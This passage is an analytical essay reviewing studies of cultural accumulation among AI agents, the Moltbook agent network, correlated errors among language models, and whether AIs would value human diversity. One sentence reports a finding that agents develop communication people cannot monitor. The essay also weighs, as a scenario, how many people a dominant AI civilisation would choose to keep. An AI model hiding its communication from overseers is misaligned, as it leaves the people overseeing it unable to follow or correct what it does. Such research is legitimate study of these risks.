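The clearest cultural accumulation so far comes from agents that started with no human text. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train small networks from random starting values. In one task, an agent had to guess a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each mistake. In another, it had to reach goals in a hidden order on a seven-by-seven grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of it. In a third, it had to find a short route through several cities without knowing where all of them were.

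Each generation learned the task alongside agents from the previous one, which it could watch performing the same task. The learners saw these agents often at first, then less and less, until they had to manage alone. They earned points only for their own performance, not for imitation, so they had to discover for themselves when copying helped.

In one version of the digit task, agents that learned from a single earlier generation did better than an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. The lone agent had settled too early on a mediocre strategy. Part of the benefit of generations therefore came from starting afresh, and resetting part of a lone agent's network also helped. But agents that could both watch their predecessors and reset did better than agents that could do only one.

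In some of the experiments, agents first learned how to learn from a demonstrator that had access to the answers but made mistakes by design. In the digit task, when the demonstrator made too few mistakes, the agents came to rely on it, and later generations accumulated less.

This is real accumulation, and the agents brought almost no human culture to it, although people designed the tasks and the training method. But every task had a best possible answer, as the homing pigeons' journey did. On the 24-city route, improvement slowed after two generations. The comparison with a lone agent also slightly favors the accumulating agents, because the formula for the lone agent's budget multiplies the number of generations by the length of each but leaves out the number of agents in a generation, which ranged from three to eight.

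### Conventions among language models

Language models start with far more than these small networks did. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a model. The program paired agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent saw only the results of its last five games, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

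With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. Some letters won more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents started with no preference. In a game with only the letters Q and M, agents built on one version of Llama picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game and about 56% by their third. They reacted differently to the same history when the two letters swapped places, and this small difference grew as more agents adopted M.

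The researchers then added agents that always played the other letter. These agents could overturn the convention once they made up a large enough share of the population, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter.

The agents clearly formed a convention, but later generations had no improvements to accumulate, because any letter works as well as another once everyone agrees on it.

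The agents may also have learned much of their behaviour from human writing. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice. The agents could therefore have been reproducing results from papers in their training data.

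In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models believed they were facing a single opponent. If agents had followed the textbook advice and stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters, and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why a determined minority could overturn the result.

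The reply is convincing about the group, since these agents did not learn from any text to settle on M. But each agent mostly repeated what had worked and switched after a failure, a strategy it could have learned from people, along with English and the idea of a game. People also bring learned strategies to such games. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

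### Retold stories and inherited advice

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Perez and colleagues had language models pass stories to one another through social networks. The design did not favour better stories, so the study can show how stories drift but not whether a population of models would improve them.

Vallinder and Hughes added selection in the same year. Their agents played a donor game, in which one player can give something up so that another gains. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation and payoffs rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and cooperation fell with GPT-4o.

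Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that the Claude result, which looks like accumulation, may have a simpler explanation. A model might tend to write a slightly more cooperative strategy each time, regardless of which agents survive. Researchers can check this by running the same population without selection, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* does for its own agents. If cooperation rises just as much, selection did not cause the rise. The agents' model was also trained on a great deal of text about human cooperation, so even real progress might consist of reproducing good advice from that text.

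*TerraLingua* gives its agents more freedom to invent. They live on a grid, where they have to find food, can reproduce, and eventually die. They can write texts that stay on the grid after they die, and later agents can read and change these texts. The agents developed cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government, and some of their texts branched into families of later versions. This shows agents building on earlier work, which the naming game could not. But a set of rules can go through many versions without becoming more useful, and the system that interpreted the agents' behaviour was built on language models. Norms and governments are also common subjects in the models' training text.

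*GlossoGen* (2026), a study of languages that agents develop among themselves, claims that current models have the "requisite ingredients" for cumulative culture, though having the ingredients is different from having a culture that keeps improving. The study also finds that agents can develop communication that people cannot monitor, even when they are not rewarded for hiding it. An AI culture might therefore become hard for people to follow long before it stopped depending on them.

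### Moltbook

The largest population of agents so far was on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents rather than an experiment. The site, modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and people can watch. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only about 185,000 active ones. Meta acquired the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

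In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether the agents influenced one another. They measured how similar posts were by using software to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The average across posts soon stopped changing, though individual posts remained very different from one another. New phrases kept appearing and old ones disappearing.

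The agents hardly seemed to learn from the site. Their later posts moved no closer to their own most popular posts than they did when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's own posts more like it either. No agent stayed influential for long. When the researchers asked on the site which agents were influential, the agents disagreed and relied on made-up references.

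*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying a month of activity by 148,000 agents. It found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. Both studies could be right if, for example, agents follow a community's norms from their first post there and then change little. But the studies disagree enough that neither result should be given much weight alone.

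*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found many of the same statistical patterns on Moltbook as in human communities. These patterns could come from real social life among the agents, or the models could be reproducing what they learned from human forums. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers an explanation similar to the second, that Moltbook is largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online. It also allows that agents may have a social life very different from human conversation.

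Li and colleagues' evidence suggests that Moltbook's culture mostly drifted. The agents had a written record of their own discussions, so storage was not the obstacle. But they did not build on that record, so it did not work as shared memory. A cultural ratchet needs agents that find the useful parts of a record and change their behaviour as a result.

Moltbook could not have shown that AI culture sustains itself, because human culture kept entering it. Many of its agents also worked as people's assistants or wrote code for them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that, by one measure, the agent that best connected others was a culture magazine that described its job as curating "what cool humans are doing". There were also doubts about whether AI was really running all the agents. The security company Wiz titled its investigation of Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human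 Can Control".

### When copying does not pay

A population can look creative simply because it contains many agents and uses a lot of computing. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) controls for this by comparing connected agents with the same number of independent agents using the same total number of tokens. That total covers every agent's tokens, including those used to make discoveries that other agents later copied.

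The first test resembled a row of 25 slot machines, some of which paid better on average than others. Ten agents played for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could look at another agent's last choice and payoff before making its own choice, but its thinking and its choice had to fit within a single allowance of 4,096 tokens. Learning from others was useful in this test, since a simple algorithm that decided when to copy earned about 26 points more over the 100 rounds than a similar algorithm that always worked alone.

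With the same number of tokens, none of the three language models did clearly better when its agents could watch one another, and their average reward per token was 30% to 52% lower. The agents copied reasonably well. For one model, 93% of copied choices were better than the best choice the agent had found by itself. But once agents could see a good machine, they stopped trying the others. Some also used so many tokens deciding whom to watch that they ran out before they could play.

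The connected agents had imitated one another at the expense of discovery, which fits Boyd and colleagues' argument about copying. Jha and colleagues tried to correct this by forcing the agents to explore in 15% of their turns and, separately, by reserving half of each allowance for playing. Neither change made the connected agents outperform the independent ones.

The second test was closer to culture. Agents wrote skill files, which are instructions that an agent reads before a task, and they could copy and revise one another's files. Access to other agents' files raised one model's average accuracy during learning by 1.3 percentage points and cut another model's token use by a third. But at equal cost, agents that shared files did not clearly outperform independent agents with either model. By the end, most of a population's skill files descended from one or two of its first revisions.

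Agents built on one another's discoveries here, but separate searches would have found everything the exchange added for the same money. Even the independent agents started with a huge amount of human culture, since they could already read instructions and write better ones.

The result applies best to agents that each pursue their own reward. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An operator who gives agents a common goal can also order some of them to explore, rather than relying on them to choose to. But cooperation on one problem doesn't show whether such a population would find new problems and build on its answers for generations.

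### Sharing everything at once

AI agents could in principle share knowledge far more fully than people do. A million agents could receive a new surgical technique, and a record of every failed attempt at it, within minutes. If culture made people powerful despite slow teaching and poor memories, agents without those handicaps ought to surpass human culture.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, add a reason why progress among agents might lead to more progress. When one agent does something new, it changes the others' situation and gives them something new to learn. Similarly, faster cheetahs put pressure on their prey to run faster, which puts pressure on the cheetahs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think human culture grew out of interactions of this general kind, and that AI agents could interact this way too.

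They also wrote that existing multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", their term for innovation that keeps building on itself. Competition alone may not be enough to sustain such innovation, because in two-player contests the range of strategies worth using shrinks as the players improve, so they eventually stop meeting anything new.

Instant sharing could make this worse. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding a better method in a given round. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If instead they all start from one of two ideas, and agents with the same starting idea try exactly the same thing, there are only two separate searches and the chance falls to about 2%. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because language models choose their words partly at random. But sharing brings agents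 to the same starting point, and those built from a few similar models may also explore in similar directions from there.

Designers could respond by making agents share less. *TerraLingua* cites research in which groups of language models, like human groups in similar experiments, innovated most when each member was in contact with only some of the others. Designers could also let separate groups work for a while before comparing results, or train agents to explore more when others are copying them. Levy had changes like these in mind when he suggested that AIs might adjust how they copy.

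A simple algorithm succeeded in the slot-machine test, which suggests that today's language models copy with poor judgement, not that machines in general cannot learn from one another. Basing an argument about superintelligent AI on that weakness would be risky. But the fixes that Jha and colleagues tried were not enough, so optimists still have to show that agents can share widely without narrowing their search.

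### A test for a self-sustaining AI culture

A self-sustaining AI culture would keep improving at open-ended tasks over many generations, with no new writing, ratings or tasks from people. The agents could start with the whole human record, since the question is whether they could go on without living people. Researchers could still measure what the agents achieved, as long as the agents never learned the scores.

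The researchers would periodically replace the agents or erase their private memories, so that knowledge survived only if agents passed it on. Ten generations would probably be too few to distinguish steady progress from an early burst. The tasks would also have to lead to new tasks, unlike a search for the shortest route.

Mathematics would be a good place to begin, since one theorem raises questions that lead to others, and a computer can check the proofs. The agents could cheat by proving endless trivial theorems. To guard against this, the researchers could set aside difficult problems that the first generation had failed to solve, and regularly test later generations on them.

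They would also need two comparison groups. One would be independent agents with the same total computing budget, as in Jha and colleagues' experiment. The other would share its work but preserve results at random instead of keeping the best, to show how much change came from drift. If the connected population kept pulling further ahead of both groups and relied on methods that earlier agents had invented, that would be strong evidence of an AI ratchet. Cook and colleagues' agents come closest to meeting the condition about human input, but their tasks were far from open-ended.

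Mathematics suits AI unusually well, so success there would not show that AI could sustain medicine or engineering. It would also not show whether people could still improve an AI culture that no longer depended on them, as the migrants from Baffin Island improved the culture of the Polar Inuit.

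## Would AI gain from human diversity?

The migrants from Baffin Island could help the Polar Inuit because they still knew how to make kayaks. Levy expects people to help AIs in a similar way, by holding different assumptions and noticing different mistakes. This would protect people only if human differences improved AI's thinking enough to justify the resources needed to keep people alive and curious, and if AIs couldn't get the same improvement with fewer resources.

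### How bias can help a group

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, is a defect in someone who works alone, but Levy argues that it can help a group whose members disagree. If two scientists favour rival hypotheses, together they will search hard for evidence for and against both.

He takes this idea from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, whose 2011 "argumentative theory" proposed that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and assess what others told them. This would explain why people argue one-sidedly for their own views but are fairly good at finding flaws in someone else's.

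A well-known card puzzle shows the effect. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back? The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break it. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone got this right, compared with 75% of small groups.

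The puzzle suits groups because most people accept the right answer once somebody explains it. But discussion can also make things worse. Levy mentions research on group polarisation, in which people who already lean the same way become more extreme after talking to one another. He therefore says a group needs genuine diversity to benefit from its members' biases.

This mechanism doesn't require the members to be human. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) applies Mercier and Sperber's theory to debates among language models, and argues that reasoning does not seem to be uniquely biological. A designer could have two AIs defend rival hypotheses and reward each for finding faults in the other's case. Levy warns that designers who remove human biases from AI might be "designing out features, not bugs", but a designer who agreed could leave the biases in. People would have to contribute more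 than stubbornness, such as a hypothesis that no AI would have thought to defend.

### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known mathematical case for diversity comes from a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that the problem-solvers in their model differ in how they represent possible solutions and how they search among them. They take turns improving a solution. Each works until it gets stuck, then another continues from there, and the team stops when no member can find anything better.

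Suppose a bridge has four possible designs, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a team is equally likely to start from any of them. The better of two engineers can turn design 1 into design 3 and design 2 into design 4, but she can't see how to improve design 3. Working alone, she averages 3.5 points. The weaker engineer can turn design 1 into design 2 and design 3 into design 4, but he can't improve design 2, so he averages 3. Any number of copies of the better engineer would still average 3.5, because they would all get stuck on design 3. The two engineers together always reach design 4.

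Hong and Page's theorem generalises this example. It assumes that:

- nobody ever makes a solution worse;
- nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, someone in the pool can improve it;
- one type of problem-solver does better on average than all the others.

A very large population drawn at random from the pool will contain many copies of the best type. A team of its top performers will therefore consist entirely of those copies, which all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team will almost certainly include every type, so it will outperform the top performers because someone on it can always make the next improvement.

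Hong and Page also ran simulations, which Smaldino, Moser and colleagues describe in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024). Solutions with random values were arranged around a circle, and each agent searched by checking points at particular distances clockwise from the current best solution. Varied teams of middling agents could outperform more uniform teams of the best agents.

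In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that the random team has someone to make every improvement while the other team is a set of clones. She also attributed the varied teams' success in the simulations to the random choice of members rather than to diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain their success. In the same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues changed the simulation so that nearby solutions had similar values, as they often do in real problems, and found that teams of experts could then do better than diverse ones. When values are completely random, skill at one problem doesn't predict skill at the next, so expertise had little chance to help in the original simulations.

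Thompson is right that the theorem's conclusion follows easily from its assumptions. But a team of clones, though artificial as a model of people, is exactly what a company gets when it runs a million copies of one model. The theorem shows that such a team could get stuck where a varied team would not. It can't show that people would be the ones to get the AIs unstuck, because it assumes that somebody in the pool can always help. If the weaker engineer could only turn design 1 into design 2, he would add nothing to the team, however different he was.

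### What a less accurate person can add

The value of a different opinion is easier to calculate when the problem is to estimate a number. Suppose many copies of an AI forecast next year's wheat harvest. Each copy's forecast is right on average, and its errors have a variance (the average squared error) of 1. The correlation between any two copies' errors is 0.9, which means that they mostly err in the same direction at the same time. If n copies average their forecasts, the variance of the result is

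0.9 + 0.1/n

Ten copies bring the variance down to 0.91 and a thousand to 0.9001. No number of copies can bring it below 0.9, because averaging removes only the errors that the copies don't share.

Now add one human forecast with a variance of 4. It is four times worse than a single AI's by this measure, but suppose that its errors are independent of the AIs' errors. The best way to combine two independent forecasts is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance, which gives a combined variance of

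(0.9 × 4)/(0.9 + 4) ≈ 0.73

The human gets about 18% of the weight and reduces the variance by almost a fifth, which a million more copies of the AI could not do. If the human's variance were 100, the combined variance would be about 0.89, barely lower than without the human. The table gives other cases, all with invented numbers.

| Added to many copies of the AI | Lowest variance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
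| One independent person, variance 4 | 0.73 |
| One independent person, variance 100 | 0.89 |
| 100 independent people, variance 100 each | 0.47 |
| 100 people, variance 100 each, with errors correlated at 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Many copies of a second AI, as accurate as the first, with errors correlated at 0.6 between the two kinds | 0.75 |

A crowd of very inaccurate people could be useful if they all made different mistakes, but people share mistakes too, and even a modest correlation between their errors removes most of the benefit. The last row is a bigger problem for Levy, because a second kind of AI that still resembled the first quite closely would help almost as much as the fairly good human forecaster.

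The human forecaster also has to be independent of the AIs. If the errors of the person with variance 4 had a correlation of about 0.47 with the AIs' average error, the best weight to give that person would be zero. For the person with variance 100, a correlation of about 0.09 would be enough to reduce the weight to zero. People who fall further behind therefore have to be more independent to remain useful. Language models learn from human writing, and many people now ask them for advice, so we can't assume that people and AIs are very independent of each other.

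Levy's caveat about people falling behind covers only part of this problem. The calculation shows that his argument depends on how closely AI systems' errors agree and how well people perform compared with the AIs, both of which researchers can measure.

### How alike are AI systems?

Copies of one model are alike, and even different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

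Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Levy's argument depends on this second pattern, because it concerns very capable AIs. But the questions themselves could explain the pattern. Good models get the easy questions right, and the ones they still get wrong may include many with one very tempting wrong answer, or an error in the answer key. Good human students might also agree on those.

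Shared errors make AIs worse critics of one another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it tended to overrate less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In Levy's account of science, a rival theorist finds mistakes that the first theorist can't see. A second AI would miss such mistakes if it had the same blind spots as the first.

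In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similar agreement on questions with no single right answer. They gave 25 models 100 requests of the kind people make to chatbots and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They used software to score how similar in meaning any two responses were. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

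A similarity score of 0.8 means little without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore came from answering the same question in the same sort of prose, but some remains unexplained, since pairs in that study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

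Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that the models favoured one metaphor. In the original researchers' data, 90% of responses to the request about time compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people make it when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people recruited online, but discarded it because they suspected AI had written most of the answers.

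### Simulated writers

Dong and Yakura (2026) supplied the human comparison for a different set of metaphors. Their July preprint, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, describes an experiment with 644 writers, 318 of them native speakers of English and 326 native speakers of 34 other languages. Each writer used the form "It feels like ... This is because ..." to describe four experiences: their most boring class, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or television programme they had seen, and the messiest room they had lived in.

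One group wrote without AI. A second received complete metaphors from GPT-4o and could use, change or ignore them. The third thought of their own metaphors and then got AI suggestions for the explanation. Non-native speakers in the two AI groups could work with the AI in their own language and translate the result.

Dong and Yakura measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the average of the others in its pool, so a lower score means a more varied pool. Without AI, native speakers scored 0.421 and non-native speakers 0.398. Receiving AI ideas made both pools less varied, at 0.457 and 0.451, and the two groups no longer differed by a statistically detectable amount. When AI helped only with the explanations, the metaphors were about as varied as without AI, at 0.426 and 0.409.

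The researchers then tried to replace the writers with AI models. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b a short description of each writer's background, including age, sex, ethnicity, first language, education, income and politics, and asked each model to write that person's metaphors. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the pools from people who had received AI ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, with 75.3% of the diversity of the writers who had worked without AI.

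Dong and Yakura tried two ways to make the models' writing more varied. First, they had the simulated non-native speakers write in their own languages before translating. This raised Claude's score to 0.528, still well below the least varied human pool. They also raised the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. The pools became more varied until their scores levelled off at around 0.50. Only GPT-4o mini exceeded that level, at the highest temperature, where about one word in seven was gibberish.

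The variety in the human-written metaphors did not come from bad writing. A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing who had written them or whether AI had helped. Among writers who worked without AI, non-native speakers produced a more varied pool than native speakers, but the panel found no clear difference in quality between the two groups.

This is the most direct evidence for Levy's premise, because it tests whether AI can reproduce the variety of a particular group of people. But it is a single experiment with one very short kind of writing, and it has not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers registered their plans for the human experiment in advance, but not for the simulations. They measured variety with software that may miss differences human readers would notice. None of the three models was among the strongest available by July 2026, and the best of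 them could not be run at the higher temperatures.

The task also gave people a large advantage, because all four questions asked about the writer's own past. The models were given each person's income but nothing about their schooldays or their worst meal. A model that has to invent a boring class will probably invent a typical one. Levy might welcome this, since people would remain different from AIs simply by living different lives. But it suggests that the models lacked the right information, and the experiment didn't test how they would have done with it.

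Richer descriptions of people make simulations of them better in some tasks. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to language models, which then answered survey questions as those people. They reported in 2024 that the models predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. An AI could interview everyone once and keep the transcripts, but the transcripts would not include anything people experienced or thought of afterwards. Predicting how someone will answer a survey is also easier than predicting what they will invent. Dong and Yakura cite this work among the evidence that simulated respondents vary less than real ones.

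To get more variety, an AI could write a metaphor, look at what it had written so far, and try to write something different, instead of imitating 644 people one at a time. Dong and Yakura didn't test this, but Schaeffer and colleagues tested something a little like it by asking models to guess what most language models would write and then choose another approach. The responses became more varied in meaning, and the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been due to chance.

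### Arguments inside one model

An AI may already get some of the benefits of disagreement without a second participant. Reasoning models are language models that learn to write out their working at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the working of two such models with that of ordinary models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models more often asked themselves questions, changed approach and tried to reconcile conflicting ideas. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted itself to object that the molecule was not benzene. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, gave the wrong answer without stopping to question its working.

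To test whether this behaviour helps, the researchers searched a smaller reasoning model for patterns of activity that occur in conversation. They artificially strengthened one associated with surprise, which was active on words such as "Oh!". The model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and it questioned and corrected itself more. In another experiment, a small model rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers started to argue with itself during training. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues with the same correct answers.

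These experiments support Mercier and Sperber's idea that argument improves reasoning, but weaken the case that the arguers must be people. However, it is hard to verify that a model's reasoning contains a "society". Kim, Lai and colleagues used another AI to identify the different voices in the reasoning, and checked that it could count the speakers in transcripts of real debates. That check doesn't show that the reasoning contains several points of view, because a single point of view can also be written as a conversation. The training experiments also used small models and simple tasks.

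All the voices in a model's internal debate use the same parameters. One voice can correct another's arithmetic, which seems to be most of what the puzzle requires. But if the model has never learned that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, none of its voices can mention it. Internal debate therefore helps most with mistakes that the model already has the knowledge to correct.

Teams of different models should have fewer shared gaps. Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal reported in 2024 that a "round table" of different language models reasoned better after discussing their answers. The table of variances suggests why this can work even when the models are fairly similar. But discussion can also remove the differences that made it useful. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) mentions research linking dense communication among AI agents to settling too early on a scientific idea.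 Jha and colleagues' agents had the same problem when they copied one another's choices.

### Is human diversity its own best model?

Levy suggests that AIs might find it more efficient to use existing cultural diversity "as its own best model" than to simulate it. The phrase echoes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that the world is its own best model. Brooks meant that a robot crossing a room can look to see where the chairs are instead of maintaining a detailed map of them. An AI could similarly ask people what they think instead of building a model of what they would say.

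Unlike chairs, however, people cost money to keep, so an AI would have to compare the cost of consulting them with the cost of building different AIs. Rough estimates support Levy's view more than one might expect. Training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model would cost about $2.75 million if each chip cost $2 an hour. If a person needs $10,000 a year to live and think, the same money would support seven people for nearly 40 years. People already exist and have each lived a different life, so they are a cheap source of separate minds.

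They are expensive as a source of answers. Once developers have trained a model, they can run thousands of copies day and night, while a person can give careful attention to only a few questions a day. An AI civilisation with a million questions a day would need hundreds of thousands of people, but could put all of those questions to one additional model. The cost of training a model of a given ability has also been falling, and the cost of feeding a person will not fall in the same way. (How many people an AI would choose to keep on these terms is a further question.)

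Developers could also change only the post-training of an existing model, which is cheaper than training a whole new one and uses far less data. The resulting models would probably be less independent, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models with the same base design share more errors. To make models differ more, developers could train them on different parts of the human record. One might learn mainly from engineers' reports and another from the writings of a single century or language. Each would know less than a model trained on everything, but the table shows that a less accurate forecaster can still be worth having.

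So far, developers have had little reason to make AIs that differ from one another. Companies compete to build the model most users will prefer, and they train on much the same web pages, so today's models may be alike partly because of what customers pay for. AIs that valued disagreement could choose to make AIs that differ more. We therefore can't infer from today's models how hard that would be.

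The best defence of Levy's claim is that an AI would struggle to simulate a critic who notices its blind spots, because it seems to need to know already what it has missed. It can ask a real critic without knowing this. But it could also get unexpected criticism from other AIs by varying their training, without knowing in advance what each would notice. These AIs might not notice everything people would, since they would all come from similar machinery and their training methods might share a flaw that nobody had thought to vary. People come from a completely different process, so they have some value as insurance even if they rarely find anything. An AI would have to decide how much that insurance was worth, and nobody has good evidence about the size of the risk it covers.

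Critics may also argue better when they believe what they are saying. Kim, Lai and colleagues cite research suggesting that diversity helps groups most when the dissent is authentic. Someone who believes a minority view keeps looking for better reasons when the argument gets difficult, whereas a devil's advocate can stop. It isn't clear what would count as authentic dissent in an AI. If persistence is what matters, training an AI to win arguments for one side might be enough.

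### Variety and useful variety

GPT-4o mini's gibberish was varied but useless. Human opinions could be too, if AIs became far better informed than people. Ignorant dissent might still help, as Levy notes, perhaps because it makes the majority explain its views. But an AI could generate naive questions itself with almost no effort, so this would be a poor reason to keep people.

Diversity makes up for a lack of ability better in some tasks than in others. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research and reports that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group estimates a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. In the wheat example, a person's forecast shifts the average a little even if they can't say where it came from, whereas a suggestion for a proof is usually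 worthless if it comes from someone who doesn't understand the problem.

Whether an AI would gain from human diversity also depends on how much it costs to test a suggestion. Suppose one human idea in a thousand is worth $10,000 to an AI and the rest are worth nothing. An untested idea is then worth $10 on average. The AI should want as many ideas as people can offer if a test costs $1, but should ignore them all if a test costs $100. However, when tests are cheap, an AI can also test huge numbers of its own variations. People would be most likely to remain useful where tests are expensive and their suggestions are much better than random ones, though they could lose that advantage as AIs improved.

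In a 2005 chess tournament that allowed players to use computers, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding when to trust which program. Programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one will usually make its play worse. People still think about chess differently from programs, but the difference rarely improves a move. People may stay useful for longer in medicine or politics, which lack the fixed rules and clear results of chess, and where people can also report what has happened to them. For example, a patient can report that a new drug causes a strange taste, which no amount of skill at pharmacology would reveal.

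How people and AIs work together would affect the value of such knowledge. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated groups whose members differed in either ability or knowledge. Groups that differed in ability did best when members with different abilities worked side by side, but groups that differed in knowledge did best in the long run when members with similar knowledge worked near one another, because this preserved the differences between parts of the network. If the same holds for people and AIs, an AI that wanted to benefit from people's knowledge should let human communities work on a problem among themselves before telling them its own answer.

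## What AI gives back to human culture and takes from it

An AI could preserve the differences between people by holding back its own answers, but Levy's argument also depends on AI's discoveries reaching people, so that they don't fall too far behind. He expects the discoveries to spread even if the AIs are unfriendly, because innovations have often spread between rival groups and many take the form of objects and surroundings that anyone nearby can use.

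The history is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Levy notes, a group that adopts a rival's innovations sometimes merges into the rival group. The people may survive, but they may lose their separate way of thinking, which is what AIs are supposed to want from them. Levy seems relaxed about a merger and suggests that the distinction between "them" and "us" might eventually become meaningless, but he also concedes that AI's culture could do people more harm than good. We therefore need to know both how well people learn from AI and how that learning affects the differences among people.

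### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides the best evidence, because professionals have recorded their games for decades and superhuman programs arrived at a known date. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used the program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning, and compared that with the chance after KataGo's own choice. A move that gave a 52% chance when KataGo's gave 55% would score 97 out of 100.

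The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs appeared in 2017. Players also became more adventurous. Each game eventually reaches a move that produces a sequence nobody has played before. This move had been coming later as the record of past games grew, but after AlphaGo it came sooner. These new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs appeared and only 0.09 points worse afterwards, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

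Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to fully explain the players' improvement. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game is already unlike any earlier one, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's line. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from AI games to the record, as if AIs had played them before 2016, the rise in human novelty hardly changed. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that observing an AI's reasoning seems to improve human decisions, which suggests one way the players learned.

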